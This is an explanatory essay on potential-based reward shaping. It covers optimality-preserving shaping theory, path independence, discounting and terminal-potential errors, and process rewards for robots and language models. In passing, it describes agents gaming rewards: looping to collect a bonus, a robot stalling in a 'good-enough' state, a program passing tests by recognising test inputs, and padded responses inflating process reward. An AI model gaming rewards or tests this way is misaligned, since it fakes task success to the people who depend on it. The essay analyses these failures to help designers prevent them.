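The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so a move from any state to any other could be possible. Usually the designer knows more. In a maze, for instance, the agent can't jump from one corner to the opposite one, and the proof's direct move from X to E might be such a jump. A bonus without the potential form might therefore be safe in every maze.

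Jenner and colleagues closed most of this gap. They start from a list of possible moves and call a shaping reward optimality-preserving if it leaves the set of best policies unchanged for every task reward and every environment that uses only those moves. They call a shaping reward *conservative* if any two infinite runs from the same state collect the same discounted total of that reward. The term comes from physics, where the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends only on the start and end points.

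A conservative reward is always a potential-based reward with a bounded potential, and the other way around. One direction is the telescoping sum. For the other, let W(s) be the total that F pays on a run from s, which is the same for every such run. A run that first moves to s′ collects F(s, s′) and then the discounted total from s′, so

W(s) = F(s, s′) + γW(s′).

If we define the potential of a state as the negative of the shaping reward still to come, Φ = −W, this becomes F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

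Their Theorem 3 states that every conservative reward is optimality-preserving, and that the converse holds if the list of moves has *distinguishing actions*. This condition means that whenever two different states can follow s, at least one environment on the list has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second, so the agent can choose between them.

To prove the converse, Jenner and colleagues consider a task whose reward is always zero. Every policy is optimal for it, so if F is optimality-preserving, every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward. Suppose the agent can follow either of two runs from the same state with certainty. Every action along the first run is optimal, so the value of the starting state equals the total of F along that run. The same is true of the second run, so the two totals are equal and F is conservative.

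When the task reward is always zero, F only breaks a tie between policies, which is hardly harmful. But the argument extends to real mistakes when there are finitely many states and actions. We can take a policy that scores below the best under F and add a small task reward for each action it takes. That policy is now the best for the task, but if the added reward is small enough, another policy still scores higher once F is included.

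Without distinguishing actions, rewards that are not potential differences can also be safe. If the agent has only one action at some state and chance decides what follows, a bonus for one of the outcomes can't change what the agent does there. A language model writing text has distinguishing actions, because each token it might add leads to a different text.

### In some environment, not in every one

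The theorem does not imply that a reward without the potential form will cause trouble in the task at hand. Ng and colleagues attach the condition themselves: other changes to the reward may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. The four-state task meets the conditions of Theorem 3, and the progress bonus is not conservative there, since from B it pays nothing on the way to the goal and a total of 2.99 around the loop. So there must be a task reward for which the bonus changes the best policy. A goal worth 2 is one, but for many others the bonus is harmless:

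| Reward at the goal | Return from going to the goal, with bonus | Return from looping, with bonus | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 3.69 | Loop |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.69 | Loop |
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.69 | Goal |
| 5 | 5.50 | 3.69 | Goal |

Looping is no longer the best policy once the goal is worth more than about 2.99. If the agent could not return from C to A, the bonus would be harmless at every positive goal value, because each run from A would collect it exactly once.

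A shaping reward can be safe for one particular task without being potential-based, although Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take the theorem to mean that any useful shaping reward must be. A small enough bonus for A→B is one example. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

But the designer can't tell that a bonus belongs to this wider class without knowing how much worse the wrong actions are than the right ones, which is what training is supposed to find out. Some methods use the agent's current estimates instead. The one in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects the shaping reward during training, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how training behaves. The potential form needs no knowledge of the environment, so it is the safest default for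 a large task, even though it is stricter than any single task requires.

### Limits of the guarantee

Adding a potential-based reward preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. Suppose a fault in the four-state task gives a reward of 0.6 each time the agent enters C. From B, looping now returns 0.6/(1 − 0.729) = 2.21, more than the 2 for reaching the goal. Adding the potential-based reward lowers these returns to 1.21 and 1, so the agent still loops. Similarly, if a program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs, a potential-based reward for partial progress leaves the advantage of that trick unchanged.

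The guarantee also does not cover the speed of learning, and a potential can make a task much easier to learn. Ng and colleagues suggest setting Φ(s) close to the best return achievable from s. In the four-state task, those returns are 1.8 from A, 2 from B, 1.62 from C and 0 from G. With these as potentials, the total reward is 0 for every correct move and 0.9 × 1.62 − 2 = −0.54 for the only wrong one, from B to C. An agent could then choose correctly by looking at the next reward alone. But a designer who knew these numbers would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential can only be an estimate. For a grid where the agent moves as intended 80% of the time and receives −1 per step, Ng and colleagues used minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

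A poor estimate can mislead the agent during training. If C has a potential of 3 instead of 0.5, the move from B to C gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, while the move to the goal gives 2 − 1 = 1. Leaving C then gives −3, which cancels the extra reward, so going to the goal is still the best policy. But an agent that has not yet learned about the −3 will head for C, and if training stops then, the designer is left with a bad policy. The theorem is about the ranking of fixed policies and does not determine which one training will have reached after a given number of updates.

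Wiewiora cites earlier results showing how long this delay can be in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal quickly. If the agent's initial Q-values are too low, the time to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values it has not yet lowered. Potentials act as initial Q-values, so a designer who sets them too low can cause the exponential delay.

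*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and finds that the potential form speeds up learning only marginally but is much less sensitive to the size of the shaping reward. This fits the theorem, because multiplying a potential by ten still gives a potential, while a bonus scaled up that much may outweigh the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that learning speed depends on the choice of potential. According to Bahrpeyma, its experiments with neural networks showed that even adding one constant to all potentials can make shaping work better, although this changes every policy's return equally.

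A potential-based reward also cannot replace an outcome reward. Used alone, it gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀) on average, so every policy is optimal, including one that never attempts the task. Jenner and colleagues proved that, for a given set of possible moves, a shaping reward preserves the best policies for every task exactly when it makes all policies equally good by itself. Early in training, an agent given only this reward might still move toward states with high potential, because it has not yet learned that it loses reward by leaving them. If it did reach the goal that way, further training would give it no reason to keep going there.

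## In what sense a potential is unique

Calling a potential unique can mean any of these:

- Each state has one value, whichever route we use to compute it.
- Only one potential produces a given shaping reward.
- A reward splits in only one way into a potential-based part and a remainder.
- Only one potential is safe to use.

An agent can gain extra reward through its choice of route only when a state has more than one value. The claim that only one potential is safe is false.

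### One value for each state

If a shaping reward comes from a bounded potential Φ, its discounted sum along every endless run from s is −Φ(s). We can therefore recover Φ(s) by adding up the discounted shaping rewards along any such run and changing the sign. If two runs from the same state have different sums, no bounded potential can produce that shaping reward.

The progress bonus in the four-state task fails this test in every state except G:

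| Start | Total bonus, going to the goal | Total bonus, looping forever | Implied potentials | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.69 | −1 or −3.69 | 2.69 |
| B | 0 | 2.99 | 0 or −2.99 | 2.99 |
| C | 0.9 | 3.32 | −0.9 or −3.32 | 2.42 |

The gap is the extra bonus the agent can collect by choosing its route. Starting at A, looping loses 1.8 in task return but gains 2.69 in bonuses, so the agent loops. The gap is largest at B, where the agent makes its choice, and discounting makes the gap smaller at A and C.

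If the totals of F along all routes from the starting state lie within δ of each other, the best policy for the shaped reward loses at most δ of task return. This is because switching to it from the best policy for the task alone can't gain more than δ in shaping rewards.

Checking one starting state is enough if the agent can reach every other state from it. If all runs from A collect the same total, so do all runs that start by moving from A to B. Subtracting the reward for that move leaves the same total for every run from B. Similarly, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change to the reward shifts the return of every run from s by the same constant k exactly when the change is potential-based with Φ(s) = −k.

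### A comparison with currency trading

A state with two values resembles a currency with two prices. Suppose a dollar buys 0.90 euros, a euro buys 160 yen and a yen buys 0.0072 dollars. The first rate makes a euro worth 1/0.90 = 1.11 dollars, but selling it through yen brings in 160 × 0.0072 = 1.15 dollars. A trader who starts with 100 dollars and goes around the loop ends up with

100 × 0.90 × 160 × 0.0072 = 103.68 dollars.

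This is arbitrage, a profit from inconsistent prices alone. Kováčová, Menz and Patel (2025) prove in *Non-conservative optimal transport* that a connected market has a consistent set of prices if and only if no loop of trades makes a profit. Consistent prices are also path-independent and unique only up to scale, since doubling them all leaves the exchange rates unchanged.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability* (2026) explains that in an arbitrage-free market, the logarithm of each exchange rate is the difference between two values, one for each currency. This is the potential form with γ = 1. The paper also shows that checking only loops of three currencies can miss a profit on a longer loop, although the three-currency check is complete for the ten major currencies in the study. Similarly, a shaping reward may look consistent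 over short routes and still favor a long one.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, in a market with trading costs, a loop may lose money even if prices are consistent, whereas a shaping reward that penalizes a loop can change the best policy, for instance by discouraging a robot from making the delivery rounds that are its task. Second, traders can often return by a different route, so two routes with different prices form a profitable loop. But an agent may be unable to go back, so a shaping reward can mislead it without any profitable loop, as in the choice between A→G and A→B→G.

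### One potential for each shaping reward

Suppose we already know that F is potential-based. Could two different potentials produce it? Let D(s) be the difference between them in state s. Both give the same reward for every possible move from s to s′, so

γD(s′) = D(s).

Without discounting, D is the same at both ends of every move, so it is constant on each connected part of the state space, though the constant may differ between parts. Only differences in potential matter, so a designer can remove the ambiguity by setting the potential of one state in each part to zero.

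With discounting, loops remove the ambiguity. In the four-state task, following the equation around A→B→C→A gives

D(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × D(A) = 0.729 D(A),

which is possible only if D(A) = 0. The same argument covers B and C, and G has a loop of its own because the agent stays there. The two potentials are therefore identical. Jenner and colleagues prove this for any finite task in which γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. A state that merely leads to a loop is also fixed, since D(s) = γD(s′) makes D zero there as well.

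It may seem odd that a constant matters with discounting. Adding c to every potential changes each shaping reward by

γc − c = −(1 − γ)c.

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, every reward falls by 0.1. The move from A to B now gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the agent loses 0.1 per step even while it stays at G. Over an endless run, the discounted changes total −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1 for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With γ = 1, as in most language-model training, the constant doesn't change the rewards for moves between ordinary states.

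### One way to split a reward

A reward that fails the potential test may still be partly potential-based. Jenner and colleagues prove that, in a task with finitely many states and actions, any reward F splits into

F = potential-based part + remainder,

where the remainder is *orthogonal* to every potential-based reward. To check this, multiply the two rewards for each possible move and add up the products. The sum must be zero.

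Only one split meets this condition. If there were two, the difference between their remainders would be orthogonal to every potential-based reward. This difference would also be potential-based, because it is the negative of the difference between the two potential-based parts. It would therefore be orthogonal to itself, so its squares would add up to zero and it would be zero on every move.

The table splits the progress bonus into a potential-based reward and a remainder, with equal weight on all five moves. The potential-based reward is the one closest to the bonus by least squares, and the remainder is the bonus minus that reward.

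| Move | Bonus | Potential-based part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B→C | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| C→A | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| B→G | 0 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| G→G | 0 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

The potential-based part contributes a total of 2.83 on every route from A. The remainder contributes 0.86 for looping forever and −1.83 for going to the goal and staying there. The difference, 2.69, equals the gap between the two values of A, so all of the incentive to loop comes from the remainder.

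The remainder is zero if and only if F is potential-based. If F is potential-based, then F plus zero is a valid split, and because the split is unique, the remainder must be zero. Conversely, if the remainder is zero, F equals its potential-based part. In a finite task the potential is also bounded, so a potential-based F is safe.

The size of the remainder is harder to interpret. None of its entries here exceeds 0.23, yet together they keep the agent away from the goal forever. The size also depends on the weight the calculation gives each move, although changing from one set of positive weights to another never makes a zero remainder nonzero or the reverse. The gap between routes is a better guide to how much an agent could gain.

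The test also has to be applied to the shaping reward alone, because an outcome reward must give some policies higher returns than others, so its remainder can't be zero.

Jenner and colleagues use the split mainly to compare rewards. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term have the same remainder. This remainder is the smallest reward, in the least-squares sense, obtainable by adding a potential-based term to either. Without discounting, the split is the *Hodge decomposition* of flows on a network. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* (2019) applies it to currency quotes and finds fair exchange rates by penalizing the part that circulates around loops.

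### Many safe potentials

Every bounded potential preserves the best policy in an infinite-horizon discounted task, so there are infinitely many safe potentials. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the guarantee extends to nearly optimal policies. A policy whose shaped return is within 0.1 of the best shaped return also has an original return within 0.1 of the best original return.

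Data on complete runs isn't always enough to identify the potential a reward contains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what one could learn about a reward from unlimited comparisons made by a person who errs more often when two returns are close. If the person compares complete runs, a potential with the same value in every starting state can't be detected, because it shifts all the returns equally. It can be detected if the person compares fragments, since these can start and stop at states with different potentials.

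One potential does have a special property: as in the four-state task, it lets the agent choose correctly from the next reward alone. This potential is V*(s), the best average return that any policy can achieve from s. If Φ = V*, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

average of [r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The best action has Q*(s, a) = V*(s), so it earns zero, and every worse action earns less. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) use this to argue that V* is the ideal potential for assigning credit. Ng and colleagues had recommended V* because it leaves only the nonzero Q-values to learn, but Zou and colleagues object that the agent doesn't know in advance which Q-values are zero.

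V* is the only bounded potential for which the best action in every state earns an average shaped reward of exactly zero. That requirement is the Bellman equation, which has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1. Other potentials can also give the best action the highest immediate reward. For example, adding a constant to V* in every state shifts all the rewards equally, so their order doesn't change. In the four-state task, the move from B to G has the higher immediate reward whenever 0.9Φ(C) is below 2, which means Φ(C) must be below about 2.22. The inaccurate value of 0.5 meets this condition, but 3 does not.

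A designer rarely knows V* in advance, so Zou and colleagues trained a neural network on related tasks to approximate it, then used the network's estimates as the potential in new tasks. A PRM trained on sampled continuations instead estimates the success rate of the model that generated them, which may change as training goes on.

### Constants, scale and the speed of learning

Even V* can be a poor potential if the agent starts with unsuitable Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the exact V* as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took much longer to settle. Starting them slightly below 0 solved this problem.

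The first update explains these results. If every Q-value starts at q, the first attempt at an action moves its value toward r′ + γq, where r′ is the shaped reward. The value rises only if

r′ > (1 − γ)q.

With V* as the potential, r′ is 0 for the best actions and negative for the rest. If q is 1, even the best actions look disappointing at first, so the agent has to try every action, often several times. If q is −1, a slightly bad action can look like an improvement, and the agent keeps repeating it. If q is 0, the best action keeps a value of 0, so the agent can't tell it apart from an action it has never tried.

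Adding a constant to the potential can correct such a mismatch. Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and initial Q-values shows why: raising every potential by c has the same effect on learning as raising every initial Q-value by c. If the task gives a reward of r on each ordinary step, Müller and Kudenko's rule amounts to adding

c = r/(1 − γ) − q

to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. Ordinary moves then raise or lower their Q-values according to the original potential alone.

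An experiment tested this on a grid, with a potential based on the distance to the goal. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the experiment used starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant added to the potential matched that value. The order of the states by potential was the same throughout.

The correction worked less reliably when the agent received −1 on every step. With γ = 0.95 and q = 0, the constant is −1/0.05 = −20. The potential still has to be zero where an episode ends, so the constant adds 20 to the reward for the final move of an episode, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of steps. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

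Müller and Kudenko also tested constants with neural networks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with constants that raised ordinary rewards by 0 or 1, and 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. It failed almost completely with constants that raised the rewards. With constants that lowered them, or with no constant, it learned faster than without shaping.

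For agents that usually take the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) similarly attributes the practical benefit of potential-based shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting values, not to more efficient random exploration.

Changing the scale of the potential can't replace the constant. Suppose the goal pays 1, other steps pay 0 and q is 0. The first arrival at the goal from a neighboring state s raises that move's Q-value only if 1 − Φ(s) is positive. If Φ(s) is above 1, the first arrival lowers the Q-value, even though the move reached the goal.

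A small scale doesn't prevent every misleading reward either. Let the potential rise evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 moves from one corner of the grid to the other, with γ = 0.95. The nth move toward the goal then pays

0.95n/48 − (n − 1)/48 = (1 − 0.05n)/48.

This is positive for the first 19 moves, zero for the 20th and negative from then on, so it penalizes the agent for progress over more than half of the route. These penalties don't change the best policy, but they make good moves look worse than untried ones. Müller and Kudenko therefore used a potential that grows exponentially, by a factor of 32 from start to goal. Each move toward the goal multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which more than offsets the factor of 0.95, so the move earns a positive reward however close the agent already is.

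## Discounting, episode endings and text

Some process rewards look like changes in a potential but do not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. A designer may leave out the discount factor or fail to specify the potential at the end of an episode. In language-model training, almost any step score can look like a change in a potential, because the text never returns to an earlier state.

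### Leaving out the discount factor

Suppose the agent maximizes a discounted return, but the designer rewards the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Each state along the way then enters the return twice. When the agent arrives at sₜ it gains Φ(sₜ) with weight γᵗ⁻¹, and when it leaves one step later it loses Φ(sₜ) with weight γᵗ. The difference is

γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) = (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ).

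For a bounded potential, the total over an endless run is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is the usual constant. The second gives the agent a reward on every step equal to (1 − γ) times the potential of the state it has just reached.

In the four-state task, where γ is 0.9, the plain changes around the loop are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. They add up to zero, so the reward looks safe. But the discounted total for one lap is

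1 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.145,

and looping forever returns 0.145/(1 − 0.729) = 0.54. With a reward of 2 at the goal, going there returns 1.9 and is still the best policy. If the goal pays only 0.4, going there returns 0.46 and the agent loops, although on the task alone the goal is worth 0.36 and the loop nothing.

A discount factor γ closer to 1 makes the interest on each step smaller but discounts later interest less. These effects cancel, so staying forever in a state with potential Φ earns a total interest of Φ, whatever γ is.

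### Stalling near the goal

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on a task from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that rewarding the plain change in this estimate creates a "semantic trap", in which the robot moves to a state with high estimated progress and stays there instead of completing the task. Their argument is the same as the derivation above, but for a robot that receives no outcome reward.

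The derivation alone does not show that the robot will stall, because progress is highest when the task is finished. Suppose the robot is holding a block just above its slot, with progress 0.9, and inserting the block raises progress to 1. The robot earns nothing while it waits, because progress doesn't change. Inserting the block earns it 0.1, plus any outcome reward. Waiting k steps first discounts the 0.1 to 0.1γᵏ, so the robot should insert the block at once.

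An agent can get more reward by stalling than by trying to finish if the attempt puts its progress at risk. Suppose an attempt to insert the block succeeds with probability p and earns an outcome reward of 1. If it fails, the block falls out of reach and progress drops to 0 permanently.

| Choice at progress 0.9 | Task reward only | With plain change | With discounted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
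| Try to insert the block | p | 1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9 | p − 0.9 |

Judged by the task reward alone, the robot should try whenever it has any chance of success. With the plain change, it should wait whenever p is below 0.45. The discounted change lowers the returns from trying and waiting by the same 0.9, so trying is always better.

The robot may also stall if it has to undo progress before it can finish. Suppose the block is stuck at progress 0.9, and the robot has to pull it out, which lowers progress to 0.3 until the block is properly in place. The robot loses 0.6 at once and later gains 0.7 for progress and 1 for the outcome. With γ = 0.98, the value that Tan and colleagues used on real robots, a gain that arrives 52 steps later is worth 1.7 × 0.98⁵² = 0.59, less than the 0.6 it lost, so the robot leaves the block stuck.

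A penalty for finishing, such as one for the energy used in the last movement, makes waiting better only if the outcome reward is missing or too small. In the first example, any penalty above 0.1 is enough when there is no outcome reward. With an outcome reward of 1, the penalty would have to exceed 1.1, and then finishing would not be worthwhile without the process reward either.

Tan and colleagues' narrower claim, that a robot may prefer a safe state to a risky attempt, is correct. They replaced the plain change with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and added a reward of 1 for completing the task. At progress 0.9 and γ = 0.98, each step of waiting gives a reward of −0.018, which cancels the interest. A careful robot that gains only 0.01 per step near the end would also receive a small penalty at each step, as with the evenly rising potential on the grid.

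When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant shaping, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. They report that the robot reached "good-enough" states and stopped. This fits the theory, but the paper doesn't specify which reward replaced the original, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the missing discount factor.

The outcome reward also came from the progress model, since a task counted as complete once estimated progress reached 0.95. The shaping preserves the best policy for that reward, so if the model mistakes a near miss for success, the robot can still learn to produce near misses.

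### The same formula with better estimates

Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, also used the discounted change. Their simulated robots chose actions in blocks of up to five steps and received one shaping reward per block. For a block of k steps, this reward was

γᵏΦ(sₜ₊ₖ) − Φ(sₜ).

The discount is γᵏ because the new state is k steps in the future. With γ instead, the agent would again get extra reward just for being in states with high potential.

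Nie and colleagues were mainly concerned with the accuracy of the potential. Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations, using elapsed time to measure progress, so they may predict rising progress even while a robot is failing. The team added examples from real executions in which a robot stalled, lost progress or recovered. If a cup slips out of the gripper, the model learns that progress is lower than before, without anyone having to specify how much lower.

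They compared their model with the one from *Robo-Dopamine* and with Robometer, another learned progress model, on 40 simulated tasks in four groups. The table gives average success rates after equal amounts of practice within each group.

| Task group | No shaping | Tan and colleagues | Robometer | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 36.7% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
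| Goal | 66.4% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 31.7% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

All three models supplied potentials for the same formula, so the differences come from their estimates, not the discounting. In the Goal group, robots did 10 percentage points worse with Robometer's potential than with no shaping. The formula did not change which policy was best, but a poor potential could still slow the search for it.

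After 30 minutes of training with the new model, real robots averaged a 60.0% success rate across three precise insertion tasks, 36.7 percentage points higher than without shaping. Nie and colleagues did not run a version with the plain change, so these results don't measure the discount factor's contribution.

### The potential left at the end

Correct discounting is not enough when an episode ends after T steps, because the telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T). The agent may control both how the episode ends, which determines Φ(s_T), and when it ends, which determines γᵀ.

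The usual remedy is to require the potential to be zero in every state where an episode ends, including when it runs out of time. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* credits this condition to earlier work, apparently Grześ (2017). Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one to do this, so the last step must not add any potential.

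With discounting, giving all endings the same potential works only if that potential is zero. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can give up after one step, finish the task in five steps for a reward of 1, or wait until time runs out after 20 steps. The table shows the task return plus the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T). It omits Φ(s₀), which is the same in every row.

| Ending | Final potential 0 | Final potential 3 | Final potential −3 |
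|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 1 step | 0 | 2.70 | −2.70 |
| Finishes after 5 steps | 0.66 | 2.43 | −1.12 |
| Runs out of time after 20 steps | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

With a final potential of 3, the agent does best by giving up immediately, because discounting shrinks this leftover reward the later it arrives. With −3, the agent does best by waiting, because discounting shrinks the loss instead.

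These incentives are easier to see if the potential is 3 in every state, including the last. Each step then has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, and the agent gives up to avoid this penalty. With a potential of −3 in every state, the agent instead receives 0.3 for each step it stays in the episode. A constant step reward is therefore safe in a task that never ends but can change the best policy in one that does. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to earlier work that shifted all rewards by a constant.

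Without discounting, when an episode ends no longer matters, and the final potential can take any value as long as it is the same for every ending. A learned progress estimate usually gives 1 to a finished task, perhaps 0.9 to a near miss and 0 to a complete failure, so keeping the last estimate as the final potential rewards the near miss.

Keeping the final potential in the reward can bring the stalling problem back even with correct discounting. Suppose the robot with the block has one step left and γ is 0.98. Waiting returns 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. Trying to insert the block, which succeeds with probability p, returns p × (1 + 0.98) on average, because success brings both the outcome reward and a final potential of 1. Waiting therefore gives the higher return if p is below about 0.45, almost the same threshold as with the plain change.

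Tan and colleagues prove their guarantee for runs that never end, and they set no potential for the end of an episode. Nie and colleagues set it to zero both when an episode succeeds and when it runs out of time. If the potential before the last step is 0.9, that step earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if the block goes in and −0.9 if it falls. The reward for success is small, but it is still exactly 1 more than the reward for failure.

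### When the state is the whole text

Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which makes the plain and discounted changes in potential identical. However, the episode's ending matters more because of how the states are defined.

The state is the text so far, and each step adds to it, so the model can never return to an earlier state. Only one sequence of steps leads to any given text, so the possible texts form a tree with the prompt as its root and the completed responses as its leaves.

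In such a tree, every step score is a change in some potential. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be any scores for the steps of a response, however arbitrary, and define the potential of a partial response as the running total:

Φ(sₜ) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ.

If we define Φ(sₜ) = Φ(sₜ₋₁) + fₜ, the process reward fₜ equals the change in potential. Each text gets a single value because it has only one history. With discounting, the corresponding definition is Φ(sₜ) = (Φ(sₜ₋₁) + fₜ)/γ.

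A test for profitable loops will therefore find nothing, since there are no loops, and neither will a test that compares two routes to the same state, since each state has only one route to it. Even the worst step score passes both tests. Even a model that writes the same sentence forty times never returns to an earlier state, because each copy makes the text longer.

States also never repeat outside language models if each state includes the whole history. A robot that circles a table returns to the same position, but its history is now longer. For loop tests to detect anything, the designer has to define the state more coarsely, for example as the robot's position or the current contents of a program.

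When the state is the whole text, the terminal condition determines whether process rewards are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. The running total at the end is the response's total process reward, so it must be the same for all completions of a prompt.

To see why, let R(y) be the outcome reward for a completed response y, and P(y) its total process reward. Training favours responses with a high R(y) + P(y). If P is the same for every response to a prompt, it doesn't affect how they rank. Now suppose that P is higher for y than for y′ by d, that R is higher for y′ than for y by d/2, and that every other response has a much lower R. Then y′ is the best response by outcome reward, but training favours y, because its R + P is higher by d/2. The shared total may differ between prompts, since the model doesn't choose its prompt.

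Suppose a PRM gives 1 for every step that looks plausible, and a correct final answer earns an outcome reward of 1.

| | Correct answer in 4 steps | Wrong answer in 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward | 4 | 12 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 12 |
| Total after taking back the process reward at the end | 1 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores 7 higher, even though the PRM may have judged every step correctly. An outcome reward above 8 would reverse the order of these two responses, but it would have to be above 26 if the wrong answer had 30 plausible steps.

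The last row applies the terminal condition by subtracting the running total on the final step. Subtracting each response's mean step reward from each of its steps would also make its total zero.

Dividing the reward by the number of steps, as in the 1/K reward that Rahman and colleagues tried, only partly solves the problem. All flawless solutions get the same total, but padding can still raise the total of a flawed one. A solution with one rejected step gets 0.6 if it has five steps and 0.95 if it has forty.

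### Progress as a change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) proposed a process reward that uses a second model, the *prover*, to try to finish partial solutions. The reward for each step is the change in the prover's probability of reaching the correct answer. The total of these rewards depends only on the prompt and on whether the final answer is correct.

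Let pₕ be this probability after step h, and p₀ the probability from the prompt alone. If the solution has H steps, the process rewards add up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_H − p_H₋₁) = p_H − p₀.

After the last step, the text already contains the answer and the prover has nothing left to do, so p_H is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The total process reward is therefore the outcome minus a constant.

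Suppose the prover solves a problem 40% of the time from the prompt. A correct solution in four steps might raise this to 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. Its step rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.6. The step rewards of a wrong solution total −0.4, whether it takes four steps or twelve. Restating the question should leave the prover's chances about the same, so it earns roughly nothing.

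These totals differ, so the reward does not meet the condition for an arbitrary outcome reward. It is safe here because the difference between the totals is itself the outcome. If α is the weight on the process reward, the combined total is

outcome + α(outcome − p₀) = (1 + α) × outcome − αp₀,

which puts all responses to a prompt in the same order as the outcome alone.

This result depends on several assumptions:

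- The return is undiscounted.
- The prover stays the same from the first step to the last. If a different prover scores later steps, the probabilities in the middle no longer cancel.
- The probability after the last step equals the checked outcome. A learned model might give a wrong final answer 0.9 instead of 0, which would add 0.9α to its total.
- Each reward is the difference between two estimates from the same model. A model that predicts the changes directly may make errors that don't cancel. If it overestimates each change by 0.02, a 50-step solution gains a full point.
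- Training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it.

The total reward depends only on the first and last estimates, so errors in the middle of a solution cancel out. If the prover's probability after step 2 is too high by 0.3, step 2 earns 0.3 too much and step 3 earns 0.3 too little.

### Rewarding each step separately

Setlur and colleagues did not train on this total. In their method, the process reward for a step counts only toward that step, and the later changes don't enter its credit. The weight of step h in the update is

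(chance that the model itself succeeds after step h) + α(pₕ − pₕ₋₁).

Crediting each step with all the process rewards from that step on would have given step h a reward of outcome − pₕ₋₁. Since pₕ₋₁ doesn't depend on which step the model chose, subtracting it would not have changed the direction of the update on average. The process reward would have had the same average effect as a second copy of the outcome reward, though it might have made the updates less noisy.

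Crediting each step separately lets the model learn from a good step in a solution that later goes wrong. But the result about totals then no longer guarantees that the best policy stays best. Suppose the model itself succeeds 30% of the time after step X, which raises the prover's chance of success by 0.4, and 40% of the time after step Y, which raises the prover's chance by 0.1. With α = 0.5, which Setlur and colleagues used to search for solutions with their two smaller models, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.45. The update favours X, although the model currently does better after Y. Favouring X could still help if the model later learns to continue from X as well as the prover does.

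The choice of prover therefore matters. If the prover is the model itself, the process reward gives the same direction of update as the outcome reward. A very weak prover fails from almost any step and a very strong one succeeds from almost any step, so the changes in their success rates are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement from one idealized update. The bound rises when the prover's progress scores vary more between the steps the model might take, and falls when the prover and the model disagree about which steps are good.

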